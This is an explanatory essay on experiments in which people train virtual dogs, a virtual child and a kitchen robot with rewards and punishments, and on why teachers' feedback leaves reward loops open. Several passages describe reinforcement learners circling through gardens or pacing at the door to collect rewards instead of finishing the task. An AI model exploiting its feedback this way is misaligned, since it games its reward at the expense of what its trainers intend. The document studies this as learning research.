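Experiment 2a had 37 teachers after three exclusions. The dog followed a script that gave it a 100 percent chance of a wrong move on the first two days, 45 percent on the third, and 10 percent on the fourth and fifth. It walked straight home on the sixth and seventh days, and on the eighth it walked the six-move loop through the garden. The teachers believed that their bonus depended on how well the dog would later do alone, although everyone received it in full. They rated the dog's responsiveness at 3.45 on average on a five-point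 scale, and nobody chose "not responsive at all".

Rewards for correct steps along the path fell slowly, by about 0.03 a day on a scale where praise is 0.5, and were still around 0.65 on the last day. Teachers gave larger rewards for steps nearer the house. The six-move loop earned the dog +0.67 on average, less than the +1.20 of the first experiment but clearly above zero. According to the 2015 paper, the loop's total reward was positive for 24 of the 37 teachers.

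Two perfect days may not convince a teacher that a dog has learned the task. Experiment 2b therefore gave 41 new teachers a dog that improved over four days, walked home perfectly for the next seven, made the loop on day 12 and became unreliable again on day 13.

| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 37 | 41 |
| Perfect days before the loop | 2 | 7 |
| Fall in reward for a correct step, per day | 0.034 | 0.047 |
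| Reward for a correct step on the day of the loop | about 0.65 | about 0.43 |
| Average total for the six-move loop | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.31 to 1.06 | −0.17 to 0.55 |
| Teachers who left the loop profitable | 24 | 21 |

After seven perfect days, the average total for the loop could no longer be told apart from zero.

### What the fading rewards concede

The second result partly supports the view that teachers phase rewards out. The longer the dog performed well, the less teachers rewarded it. If rewards had kept falling at the same rate, they would have reached zero about nine days later, so the experiment may have stopped too soon.

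The average was near zero because positive totals from some teachers offset negative totals from others. About half of the teachers, 21 of 41, still gave net positive reward for completing the loop. Teachers also differed in how they treated the well-trained dog. Ho found a statistically clear decline in feedback over the perfect days for only 17 of the 41, and only three of those 17 stopped rewarding the dog altogether.

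The six-move loop is also a hard one for the dog to gain reward from, because it passes through two garden tiles. The four-move loop leaves out one reward and one punishment. By day 12 the reward for a correct step had shrunk to about 0.43, and the six moves totaled only +0.19, so the average punishment for stepping into the garden must have been larger than 0.43. The four-move loop would therefore have earned more than the six-move loop. If leaving the garden earned as much as a correct step, the average punishment was about 0.77 and the four-move loop would have earned roughly +0.5. If leaving the garden earned nothing, the four-move loop would still have earned about +0.3. These are estimates, since the dog never walked the four-move loop, but they suggest that the best-known way to collect extra reward still worked on average.

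Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher who thought of rewards as incentives could have removed the reward loop by cutting rewards quickly, instead of waiting for them to fade. The slow decline doesn't look much like such a correction. It might just as well have happened because teachers felt that a trained dog needed less feedback, or because they were getting bored.

The teachers kept rewarding correct steps even though they knew the dog had improved. At the end of each day they rated its ability, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the scripted chance of a correct move in Experiment 2a, and 0.93 in Experiment 2b.

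The teachers were less good at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. Ho and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 for Experiment 2a and 0.49 for 2b. The 2015 paper reported 0.85 for Experiment 2a, so the strength of this link is uncertain, but in every version the teachers judged ability better than improvement. This makes sense because a day of six moves or fewer gives some idea of how good a dog is, while judging improvement requires two such estimates.

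### Online teachers, imaginary dogs and one small map

Nobody in these experiments trained a real dog. Biscuits were free, shocks hurt no animal, and sessions ended before anyone could grow tired of a badly trained pet. Ho found little sign that dog owners taught better than other people. A third of the teachers in Experiment 1a owned a dog, and they were no more likely than the others to avoid the loop. In Experiment 2a, owners left the loop more profitable than non-owners did, at +1.16 against +0.44.

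One result hints that practice matters. In Experiment 2b, the 16 teachers with some experience of training dogs reduced their rewards much more consistently than the other 25. Their average total for the loop was slightly below zero, though not reliably lower than that of the rest. These comparisons involve small groups, and Ho made many of them. In Experiment 2a, for instance, self-described liberals had a far higher average total for the loop than conservatives did, but that difference almost disappeared in Experiment 2b. The possible effect of dog-training experience needs a separate study, preferably with professional trainers.

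The map also limits the results, because Ho and colleagues designed it so that a sensible person who rewards correct moves would create a loop that earns net reward. This makes it good for telling two kinds of teaching apart, but 36 out of 39 is not an estimate of how often loops arise when people train dogs or bring up children. The same feedback would do no harm in a task where a wrong move can't lead back to an earlier stage.

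The single moves in Experiment 1 also make it hard to tell whether feedback is an incentive or a message, because the learner makes only one choice. The teachers knew that every dog would eventually have to walk the whole route, but they never saw a dog do so. Nearly half of them also told Ho that they had changed how much they rewarded or punished during the session, so even here the rewards and punishments were not perfectly fixed.

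A later experiment suggests that the feedback people give for an action depends heavily on what came before it. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) had 243 online teachers guide a learner toward one valuable object among 64, which differed in six features such as color and shape. The learner again followed a script. Its fourth choice always shared two features with the target, but some teachers saw it keep the feature it had got right on both previous choices, while others saw it drop every feature it had got right and match two new ones.

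The two choices were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points. On a scale from −2 to 2, teachers gave −0.27 to the learner that kept its earlier success and −1.32 to the one that abandoned it. The task contains no loops, so it can't confirm that people create them elsewhere, but it shows that feedback for an isolated move may differ from the same teacher's feedback in the middle of a lesson.

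Experiment 2 put the moves back into a lesson, but the dog followed a script and could not respond to feedback. It walked the loop with a net positive reward only once, on the day the script called for it. A teacher who saw her dog circle the flowerbeds day after day might have realized that it was doing so to collect rewards, and stopped giving them.

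## What happens when people train live learners

In a third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced the scripted dog with programs that learned from the teacher's feedback. If her feedback gave a loop a positive total reward, the dog could now discover it. Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c each had 180 online teachers, divided among six kinds of learner.

Each teacher trained one dog for ten game days in the same garden as before. The dog started every day at the bottom left, and the day ended when it entered the house or had taken ten steps. After each step the teacher pressed one of five buttons, which matched the five marks on the earlier slider. As in the scripted lessons, she believed that the dog was learning from her and that her bonus depended on its later performance.

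In Experiment 3a, 80 percent of the time the dog made the move it currently ranked best. Otherwise, it picked one of the other available moves at random. Experiment 3b removed the random moves. Experiment 3c brought them back but replaced the dog with a child.

### Four learners that collect rewards

Four of the six learners treated feedback as reward to maximize. Two of these used Q-learning with eligibility traces and a learning rate of 0.9, so a single new experience almost replaced the old estimate.

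To see what the traces do, suppose every entry in Fido's table is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. He steps up from the start and gets a biscuit, so the entry for that step rises to 0.9. He steps up again and gets another biscuit, and the entry for the second step also rises to 0.9. By then the trace of the first step has faded from 1 to 0.45, which is the discount factor times the trace's decay rate of 0.5. The second biscuit therefore also adds 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.405, to the entry for the first step, bringing it to 1.305. Without the trace, Fido would have had to walk the path again before the second biscuit counted toward the first step. The program wipes the older traces whenever Fido makes a move that his table doesn't rank highest.

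The other two reward-maximizing learners were model-based planners with a complete map of the garden. They also used a learning rate of 0.9. After every move they recalculated the best policy for the whole garden, so new feedback on one tile could change their behavior everywhere at once.

Each method came in a neutral and an optimistic version. The neutral learners started with every number at 0. The optimistic Q-learner started with 3.5 in every entry of its table, about what Fido could collect by earning a biscuit for every step home. The optimistic planner initially assumed that every move would earn a full biscuit.

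Optimism is a standard way to make a program explore. An optimistic learner rates an untried action above one that has produced less reward than predicted, so it tries nearly every action before settling on one. A neutral learner tends to repeat the first action that brings a reward.

### A learner that treats feedback as evidence

The remaining two learners were action-signaling. Such a learner assigns a probability to every policy the teacher might have in mind. In this garden, three corner tiles allow two moves each, four edge tiles allow three, and the center tile allows four, which makes 2³ × 3⁴ × 4, or 2,592, possible policies.

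After each piece of feedback, the learner updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each policy's old probability by how likely the feedback would be if that policy were the target, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Ho and colleagues give the likelihood of feedback f as

1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the move was correct

1/(1 + e^(2f)) if the move was wrong

The number 2 sets how sharply the learner separates the two cases. For the five buttons, the formulas give:

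| Feedback | If the move was correct | If the move was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shock (−1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Scolding (−0.5) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Nothing (0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Praise (0.5) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Biscuit (1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Suppose Fido stands on the second tile of the path, where he can go up, down or right, and has no idea which of these the teacher wants. Each has a probability of one third. He steps up and gets a biscuit. The probability that up is the correct move becomes

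(1/3 × 0.88) / (1/3 × 0.88 + 2/3 × 0.12) = 0.79

and the other two moves fall to about 0.11 each. A second biscuit for the same step raises the probability to 0.96. Praise is weaker evidence, and a single word of it would have brought the probability from one third to only 0.58.

If Fido instead steps right, into the flowers, and gets a shock, the probability of stepping right falls to 0.06 and the probabilities of the other two moves rise to 0.47 each. He has learned to keep out of the garden there but still doesn't know which way to walk along the path. When the teacher does nothing, the probabilities stay the same.

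On each tile, the learner takes the move most likely to be correct, which it works out by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that include each move. More biscuits make it surer of a move it already prefers, but they give it no reason to go back and repeat that move, because it isn't trying to collect biscuits.

The two action-signaling learners began training with different probabilities assigned to the possible policies. One started with a *uniform prior*, which gives all 2,592 policies the same probability, so feedback on one tile doesn't change the learner's estimates for any other tile.

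The other learner started with a *state-reward prior*. It assumed that the teacher wanted the best policy for some world in which each tile is worth 1, 0 or −1. Many such worlds have the same best policy, so only 398 policies remained, and the learner could draw conclusions about one tile from feedback on another. Early biscuits on the path can mislead it, because they may suggest that the path tiles themselves are worth 1 and that the teacher wants the dog to stay on them.

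### What a scripted teacher can achieve in ten days

People might fail at this task only because ten days is too short to teach the learner anything. To check this, Ho and colleagues had simulated teachers train the learners from Experiment 3a. Each teacher followed one of two fixed strategies, with 1,000 teachers for each combination of learner and strategy.

| Move | Incentive strategy | Signaling strategy |
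|---|---|---|
| Entering the house from the path | Large reward | Large reward |
| Earlier correct step along the path | Nothing | Moderate reward |
| Leaving the garden for the path | Nothing | Moderate reward |
| Stepping back along the path | Moderate punishment | Moderate punishment |
| Stepping into the garden | Moderate punishment | Moderate punishment |

The incentive strategy taught all six learners the route. Neutral learners learned it faster than optimistic ones, and planners were usually faster than Q-learners, as expected, because they use information better.

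This strategy also worked for the action-signaling learners because the simulated teachers punished steps back along the path. Rewarding the house and punishing the garden alone would not give these learners enough information. On the second tile, the teacher punishes Fido for going down and for going right, which leaves up as the only plausible choice even though the teacher never rewards it.

The signaling strategy worked mainly with the action-signaling learners. The neutral Q-learner did noticeably better than the other three reward-maximizing learners because it explored less and stuck to rewards it had already found. If a moderate reward is half as large as a large one, the four-move loop through the garden earns a net reward of 1 per round, and it beats going home when the discount factor is above about 0.83.

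The simulations show that ten days were enough to train every learner if the teacher used the right strategy from the start. They can't show how long a person would need to discover that strategy. Ho and colleagues also chose the learners' starting values so that simulated teachers could train them in the time available.

### On the path but outside the house

People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. Over the last four days, the share of steps spent on the path did not differ detectably among the six learners in Experiment 3a or 3c. In Experiment 3b, the action-signaling learners were almost always on the path, and the odds that a reward-maximizing learner was on it were still about 27 to 1. Staying on the path is a limited achievement, though, because a dog that paces back and forth in front of the house is also on it.

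To measure whether teachers had taught the whole task, Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner got home in fewer than seven steps, which means four or six because every trip home takes an even number. Cutoffs of five and nine steps gave similar results.

In Experiments 3a and 3c, random moves limit how high this measure can go. A dog that knows the route perfectly but makes a random move a fifth of the time walks straight home on only 41 percent of days. It gets home within six steps on about 69 to 77 percent of days, depending on how it leaves the middle of the garden.

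The action-signaling learners succeeded more often in all three experiments, and their lead grew from day to day. The table gives the differences that Ho and colleagues estimated with logistic regression, a method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. A positive number means the learner named first was more likely to have a successful day. The starting difference is the difference at the beginning of training, and the second number is how much it changes with each further day.

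| Comparison | Experiment 3a | Experiment 3b | Experiment 3c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-signaling over reward-maximizing | 0.35, then +0.07 | 1.71, then +1.03 | 0.40, then +0.11 |
| Planner over Q-learner | −0.48, no clear change | −5.21, no clear change | −0.79, then +0.13 |
| Neutral over optimistic | 0.44, no clear change | 2.00, no clear change | −0.36, then +0.15 |
| Uniform over state-reward prior | 0.57, no clear change | 1.38, no clear change | 0.39, then −0.10 |

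The numbers are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Their direction is easier to interpret than their size. A learner without random moves tends to repeat the same walk, so it succeeds on almost every day or almost none, which is probably why the values for Experiment 3b are so large.

In Experiments 3a and 3b, planners were harder to train than Q-learners, and optimistic learners were harder to train than neutral ones. In Experiment 3c, neutral learners started behind optimistic ones but improved faster and, by the regression's estimates, overtook them around the third day. Planners started behind Q-learners and caught up around the sixth or seventh day. Ho and colleagues describe people as less successful with planners in this experiment too, but that is true only of the first part of training.

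The learner with the uniform prior did better at first than the one with the state-reward prior, which had to learn that only the house mattered. This wrong initial assumption delayed the state-reward learner by a few days, but it eventually did just as well. The reward-maximizing learners, however, kept circling because the teacher's feedback rewarded them for it.

In an earlier run of the experiment, reported in Ho's thesis, training failed for some learners at the last step into the house. The 118 teachers trained four of the learners, which again made 20 percent of their moves at random. By the end, an action-signaling dog on the tile next to the house went in 80 percent of the time, the most that the random moves allow. The Q-learners went in about half the time, and entering the house never became the planners' dominant choice. Some turned back along the path, and others went down through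 the garden.

### Why the better maximizer is the worse pupil

A planner can start to go wrong after one day of perfect behavior. Suppose a neutral planner walks straight home and gets a biscuit for each of the four steps. With a learning rate of 0.9, it then expects a reward of 0.9 for each of those steps and 0 for every other move. The next day, it reaches the fourth tile. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the house is worth 0.9, but repeatedly stepping back for nothing and forward again for 0.9 is worth 4.26, so the planner turns back.

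If the teacher punishes that step with a shock, the planner looks for another way to earn the same biscuits. It tries steps back that she hasn't punished yet, and then the way through the garden. A shock for entering the garden lowers the planner's estimate for that move to −0.9. But once she has rewarded the step out of the flowers, the other three moves of the loop can still earn 0.9 each, so the loop remains worthwhile. She can block every other way back with punishments alone, but to block this one she also has to lower her rewards.

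A neutral Q-learner that has had the same perfect day behaves very differently. Its table holds positive numbers for the four correct steps and 0 for all other moves, so on the fourth tile, entering the house has the largest entry. In an experiment without random moves, it walks home again and gets another four biscuits, which strengthens the habit. It looks well trained, but it hasn't found the loop.

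An optimistic Q-learner will not settle so soon. Its entry for going into the house starts at 3.5, and a biscuit brings that down to

3.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 3.5) = 1.25

Fido has just received the largest reward on offer, and the entry has fallen by almost two thirds. On the next visit he tries something else. Suppose he steps back to the third tile and gets a shock, while one of the moves from there still has its original 3.5. The entry for stepping back becomes

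3.5 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 3.5 − 3.5) = 2.29

So the step that led to a shock now ranks above the step that led to a biscuit. More experience will correct these numbers, but by then Fido will have explored most of the garden and is much more likely to have found the loop that yields a net reward.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the better a learner is at maximizing reward, the worse people seem to be at training it. If people designed their feedback as an incentive, a better maximizer should instead reach the intended behavior sooner, as the planners did with the simulated incentive strategy.

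The broad pattern supports this, though the ranking of individual learners is less certain. Ho's thesis also describes an earlier version of Experiment 3b, without random moves and with milder optimism. It reports how many teachers saw at least one perfect four-step day:

| Learner | Teachers with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Action-signaling, uniform prior | 31 of 31 |
| Action-signaling, state-reward prior | 26 of 28 |
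| Q-learner, neutral | 26 of 30 |
| Planner, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Planner, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Q-learner, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

One perfect day is an easy standard to meet. By this measure, the neutral Q-learner was nearly as easy to teach as an action-signaling learner, so people can train a reward-maximizing learner if it is bad enough at finding rewards. Planners did no worse than Q-learners overall: 31 of 55 planners met the standard, compared with 28 of 60 Q-learners. Optimism made a much larger difference than planning in this version, which may be partly because an optimistic Q-learner needs time to try everything.

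### Teachers who kept paying

To find out whether teachers adapted, Ho and colleagues compared the feedback for the first three correct steps across the six learners. In Experiment 3a, teachers started at about 0.63 for the first of these steps and gave a little more for each step nearer the house. Their rewards fell by only about 0.01 a day. If every correct move earned 0.6, a learner that doesn't discount future rewards would gain reward by repeating the short loop unless the punishment for stepping into the garden exceeded 1.8, but the strongest button was worth only 1.

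Teachers of reward-maximizing learners did not reduce their rewards faster than teachers of action-signaling learners. In Experiment 3a, teachers even gave planners slightly larger rewards for correct steps than they gave Q-learners. In Experiment 3b, teachers gave relatively larger rewards for the steps nearest the house when the learner was a reward maximizer.

This could easily become a vicious circle. In the earlier experiments with a scripted dog, teachers slowly lowered their rewards as the dog kept performing well. Teachers have no such reason to lower rewards for a dog that keeps turning around at the door, and a teacher who thinks the dog has misunderstood may praise the correct steps more warmly to make herself clear. This increases the net reward the dog gets from the loop. Ho and colleagues did not ask the teachers why they rewarded as they did, so this explanation is only a possibility.

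Experiment 3b tests whether random moves explain why reward-maximizing learners did worse. When a fifth of the dog's steps are random, a teacher might mistake a deliberate detour for an accident. The experiment removed the random moves, so every step showed what the dog had learned. Reward-maximizing learners still did worse, which means random moves can't be the whole explanation.

Noise may still have affected how teachers adapted. Rewards for the first correct step fell by 0.027 a day in Experiment 3b, about three times as fast as in Experiment 3a. The decline did not differ detectably between kinds of learner, and by the tenth day rewards had not fallen far enough to make the short loop unrewarding. In the regression, the average reward for each of the loop's two path steps was about 0.4. If leaving the garden earned the same, the loop would still have given a small net reward even if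 the teacher used the full shock.

Experiment 3c replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old boy who likes to play in the mud. Teachers had to guide him along a wooden floor to the bathroom while keeping him off a white carpet. They could scold him harshly or mildly, do nothing, or give mild or high praise. The map and learning programs were the same as in Experiment 3a. Teachers again had more success with the action-signaling learners, and their feedback did not differ detectably between any of the six learners.

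The child version makes it unlikely that the loops came from beliefs specific to how dogs should be treated, or from a habit of giving them biscuits. It can't show how real children respond, because the teachers knew that Alex was virtual and his behavior came from the same six programs as the dog's.

### Was ten days long enough to notice?

Ho's thesis reaches a different conclusion about adaptation from the published paper. In the earlier version of Experiment 3b, several teachers wrote that they had realized the dog was trying to get more rewards from them and had changed the size of their rewards in response. Ho then looked at the days around each dog's first perfect walk and found that teachers of reward-maximizing learners had lowered their rewards for steps along the path. On average, they lowered them enough to remove the loops that gave a net reward, and their dogs then learned the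 whole task.

The published analysis found no evidence that teachers adapted to the kind of learner they had. The two findings can both be right, because they cover different sets of teachers. Ho's graph includes only teachers who had at least one perfect day, which selects people whose rewards happened to suit the dog and leaves out, for example, 28 of the 30 who trained an optimistic Q-learner. The published regression averages over everyone in a group, so it could miss a minority who adapted.

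Rewards can also decline equally with both kinds of learner for different reasons. A teacher may give less reward to an action-signaling dog because it has learned the route, and to a circling dog because she has realized that it is circling to collect rewards. The published test checks for a steeper decline with reward-maximizing learners, so it would miss this kind of adaptation.

Ho asked teachers whether they would prefer 500 dollars for certain or a 15 percent chance of a million dollars, as a rough test of whether they reason past their first impulse. Those who chose the gamble were more successful at training reward-maximizing dogs (p = 0.018). But answers to the same question had not predicted teachers' feedback in his earlier experiments, and he tested several such traits, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

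The teachers saw at most 100 moves over ten days of up to ten moves each. A dog can complete the four-move loop only twice in a day, and if a fifth of its moves are random, it gets through a given loop without a random move only 41 percent of the time. A teacher in Experiment 3a would therefore have seen few uninterrupted loops. An optimistic Q-learner may also spend much of the ten days exploring, which looks to a teacher as if the dog is ignoring feedback.

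The learners could have responded quickly to a change of strategy, at least if they were planners. When a teacher stops rewarding a step that used to earn a biscuit, a single visit cuts the planner's estimate of the reward from 1 to 0.1, and the planner makes a new plan before its next move. A teacher who understood the problem on the eighth day could still have rescued the lesson. But teachers ran short of time to notice the loop, particularly when random moves obscured it.

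Each person also trained only one learner. Someone who had spent ten days watching a dog turn back at the door might have rewarded a second dog differently from the start.

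## Why people reward this way

The teachers in the garden task repeatedly rewarded moves that kept their dogs out of the house. Ho and colleagues think the teachers meant each reward as a message that the move was correct. But people also use rewards to encourage a learner or to show it what to do next, and they differ in what they mean when they give no feedback. Some teachers may not have foreseen that their rewards would create a loop.

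### From loops to messages

The argument of Ho and colleagues has three steps:

- A teacher who expects the dog to collect as much reward as it can will avoid profitable loops, or remove them once the dog starts circling.
- Most teachers create such loops and do not remove them.
- So most teachers do not expect the dog to collect as much reward as it can.

The garden experiments give good evidence that teachers create loops, but it is less certain that teachers would avoid them if they expected the dog to maximize reward. The designers of the bicycle program and the soccer robot knew that their programs maximized reward, and they still left a loop open. Ho and colleagues call such loops a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. So a teacher may expect the dog to maximize reward and still not work out that this will lead it into a loop.

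The teachers' answers about mixtures of feedback are consistent with this objection. Nearly all of them expected a dog to accept some scolding to get praise later, as a dog that adds up its rewards would.

The live lessons are better evidence for the argument because the dogs in them did circle, and the teachers of those dogs did not reduce rewards any faster than other teachers did. But these teachers had little time to notice the loops, and Ho's thesis describes some who noticed them.

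A teacher might also notice the loop but decide that closing it is too much work. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that a teacher who rewards each step toward a goal then has to punish every way back, and longer tasks have more ways back. This could explain why people leave loops open in a large task. In the garden, however, the teacher can remove the loop without effort by no longer rewarding the steps before the last one. In the first experiment the slider started at "doing nothing", yet only 10.5 percent of the settings were within 0.05 of that mark.

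Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only that teachers expect the dog to plan ahead to collect reward. A teacher could instead expect a short-sighted dog that repeats whatever just earned it a biscuit. Judging every move works well with such a dog, and the teacher need not think of her biscuits as messages. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that incentives and messages are not the only possible strategies.

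Ho and colleagues also concede that a biscuit can mean "correct" only because dogs like biscuits. If rewards and punishments were arbitrary signs, a teacher could just as easily give shocks for correct moves and biscuits for wrong ones, which seems unlikely. This doesn't defeat their argument, since Fido can like biscuits enough to take one as approval without going back for more. But a reward can then be both an incentive and a message, and they expect people to mix the two in many settings.

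### Why a message would work better

*Social is special* examines how a learner should treat feedback from another person. The answer depends on the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is a reward because the experience itself is good. Opening the jar has value because it leads to honey. A learner can treat a teacher's praise as a reward to get more of, like the honey, or as information about which actions have value.

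Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to walk to a button and peck it, and gives it food for each step toward the button. If the pigeon treats the food as information, it concludes that the button is worth reaching. If it treats the food as the goal, then, like Fido, it has a reason to pace back and forth to collect more.

The two kinds of learner also behave differently once the teacher leaves. Ho and colleagues describe a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she gradually stops once he is no longer there to give it. If she takes his praise as information that sharing is a good idea, she learns nothing new from his silence and keeps sharing. She may then find that sharing wins her friends, or come to enjoy it for its own sake.

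A learner can also use feedback on one action to infer the value of actions that the teacher has not yet judged. For example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the counter and a shiny knife. He can work out that she objects to the whole plan, so a single scolding also covers climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife.

This is an argument about what would work best, and people may not behave that way. Much of the supporting evidence in *Social is special* comes from studies of imitation. In one, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, and then did what the adult had been trying to do. That shows that small children can infer a goal they have never seen anyone reach, but not that they interpret praise the same way. Ho and colleagues say researchers have rarely tested these abilities with reward and punishment.

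*Social is special* also differs from the later garden paper on what feedback means. It treats feedback as a signal of how good an action or a situation is, while the garden paper treats it as a signal of whether a move was right. A teacher who judges how good the dog's position is would praise the dog more on the fourth tile than on the second, and might still praise it for stepping back along the path, since the path is a good place to be. This would fit the slightly larger rewards that many teachers gave near the house, and also the state trainers, who rewarded the dog for stepping onto the path from any direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may instead have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the full route, or assumed that the dog already distinguished path tiles from garden tiles.

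### What people expect a punishment to do

If people think of punishment as a message, they should expect a harmless punishment to work as long as its meaning is clear. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people thought harmless punishments with a message would be as effective as harmful ones. *Punishment*, a conference abstract of the same research, reports three more experiments. In some situations people preferred a punishment that imposed no loss on the offender. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected an offender to learn more when the punisher's intention was easier to work out.

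This suggests why a teacher might leave the garden loop in place. If she thinks the dog only needs to know that it made a mistake, she has no reason to make the shock for entering the garden large enough to outweigh three rewards.

But these experiments are about punishment, and the circling dog is after rewards. A matching experiment on rewards would test whether people expect a worthless token of approval to teach as well as a biscuit. The garden experiment with only verbal feedback comes closest, since praise and scolding produced about as many loops as biscuits and shocks.

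People also think that the effect of a punishment depends on how the offender understands it. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments meant to hurt the offender with punishments meant to undo the harm. A court might, for example, jail a vandal or make him scrub the wall. Participants expected the offender to improve more after a punishment that undid the harm. When offenders were mistaken about which kind they had received, participants based their predictions on the offenders' beliefs rather than the actual punishment.

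An incentive theorist could reply that threats also work through beliefs, since a fine deters only people who know about it. That reply does not as easily explain why people expect offenders to improve more after a punishment that repairs the damage than after one designed to hurt. But the studies measured what observers predict, not whether offenders change.

Praise can even have the opposite effect from a reward. Ho and colleagues cite experiments by Meyer and others in which participants interpreted a teacher's comments on their work. They took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one if they believed the teacher did not know how able they were, and the reverse if they believed the teacher did know. This is presumably because a teacher who knows a student's ability and still praises ordinary work does not expect much. The garden model cannot reproduce this reversal because, in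 it, feedback depends only on whether the move was correct.

A message can also fail because the learner distrusts the teacher. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes a study in which authorities punished people in imaginary societies. Before and after learning of the punishment, participants rated how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish and biased it was, and how wrong the punished act was. How much they changed their minds depended on their initial beliefs, so people can draw different lessons from the same punishment.

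The message may be meant for observers rather than the learner. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* presents a model of people who also consider what observers will think of their motives. A teacher in the garden might avoid strong shocks so that the experimenters don't think her cruel. Her concern for her reputation, rather than for what the dog understands, would then help keep the loop's net reward positive.

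Ho and colleagues argue that the message account is compatible with brain imaging, which shows that praise activates some of the same regions as money. They point out that the brain can represent rewards from different sources in the same way and still learn from them differently. For example, a person can enjoy a compliment and also consider what it implies about her work.

### Encouraging a robot in a kitchen

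In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Sophie used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75.

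Teachers could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to tell her that the reward was about it. The program treated these rewards like any others, but the experimenters could see from the clicks what the teachers had in mind.

On average, 69.8 percent of the rewards were positive. A robot that bakes well earns more praise, so Thomaz and colleagues looked separately at the first quarter of each session, when Sophie was still far from behaving correctly. Most teachers were already giving more positive than negative rewards. Several said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Teachers may have wanted to encourage her, or given up on negative rewards because she did not visibly react to them.

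A teacher who dislikes punishing is more likely to leave a loop that gives the learner a net positive reward. But the garden teachers in the first experiment used reward and punishment about equally and still created loops, so loops can form without a surplus of praise.

Encouragement helps explain why teachers kept rewarding the scripted dog after seven perfect days. If a biscuit only means "correct", the dog had already received that message many times. But a teacher who wants to keep the dog motivated, or fears that it will stop working without biscuits, has a reason to continue. Encouragement could also explain why rewards stayed high for dogs that kept turning back at the door, since a struggling learner seems to need it.

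Many of Sophie's teachers also used rewards to tell her what to do next. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but eight teachers gave more than half of their object-specific rewards for objects other than the one Sophie had last used. The clearest sign is that 15 of the 18 teachers gave a reward for the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of her. She had done nothing useful with it yet, so they must have been suggesting that she pick it up.

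Such a hint can also create a loop. Suppose Sophie turns to face the shelf and her teacher rewards the bowl, meaning "take that". The program credits the reward to Sophie's last action, turning to the shelf. If she turns away and back again, the teacher may repeat the hint, and Sophie gets another reward without picking up the bowl.

Even so, 17 of the 18 teachers taught her to bake, a much higher success rate than people had with most reward-maximizing dogs. The task may have helped, because Sophie can pick up the spoon and put it down repeatedly but cannot add the flour twice without starting over. Her discount factor of 0.75 was also only just above the 0.74 at which the four-move loop in the garden becomes worthwhile. The teachers were also unusually familiar with machine learning, rating their experience at 3.7 on average on a seven-point scale.

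Teachers gave increasing amounts of feedback over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected the amount to fall as the session went on. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action. Teachers said they had realized that their feedback was helping even when Sophie did not respond at once. Many noticed that she seemed to improve in sudden jumps, as Q-learners often seem to. Many also stopped clicking on objects when they saw that it made no difference.

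People can form a fairly accurate picture of a learner from its behavior and change how they teach, so it is more puzzling that so few garden teachers removed the reward loop. But clicking on an object had no visible effect, whereas a circling dog that gets biscuits keeps returning to the rewarded tiles, which a teacher could easily take as progress.

### What silence means

Sophie's teachers could stop as soon as they were satisfied. If a lesson continues after that, people tend to give less feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, cite earlier work in which teachers gave neutral feedback more often as time went on and gave more explicit feedback again when the learner made mistakes. This makes sense if teachers use feedback to communicate, because they have little left to tell a learner that already knows the task.

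But the silence can undo the lesson if the learner counts it as a reward of 0. Suppose Fido expects a reward of 1 for a step and has a learning rate of 0.5. Over three visits without feedback, his estimate falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Cobot, a program that learned from its users' feedback how to take part in an online chat room, handled silence in roughly this way, according to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014). *Social is special* cites Cobot to support the claim that machines often unlearn what people first taught them.

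Some teachers use silence as a signal from the beginning. Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified teachers by whether they responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and whether they responded to more than half of its wrong ones.

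The table shows how often people used each strategy and what effect it would have in the garden if every reward were worth 1 and every punishment −1. Loftin and colleagues label the counts as participants, but the total is higher than the number of people who took part, so the counts must be training sessions.

| Strategy | Correct move | Wrong move | Sessions | One round of the four-move loop | One step back and forward on the path |
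|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | +2 | 0 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | +3 | +1 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 0 | 0 |

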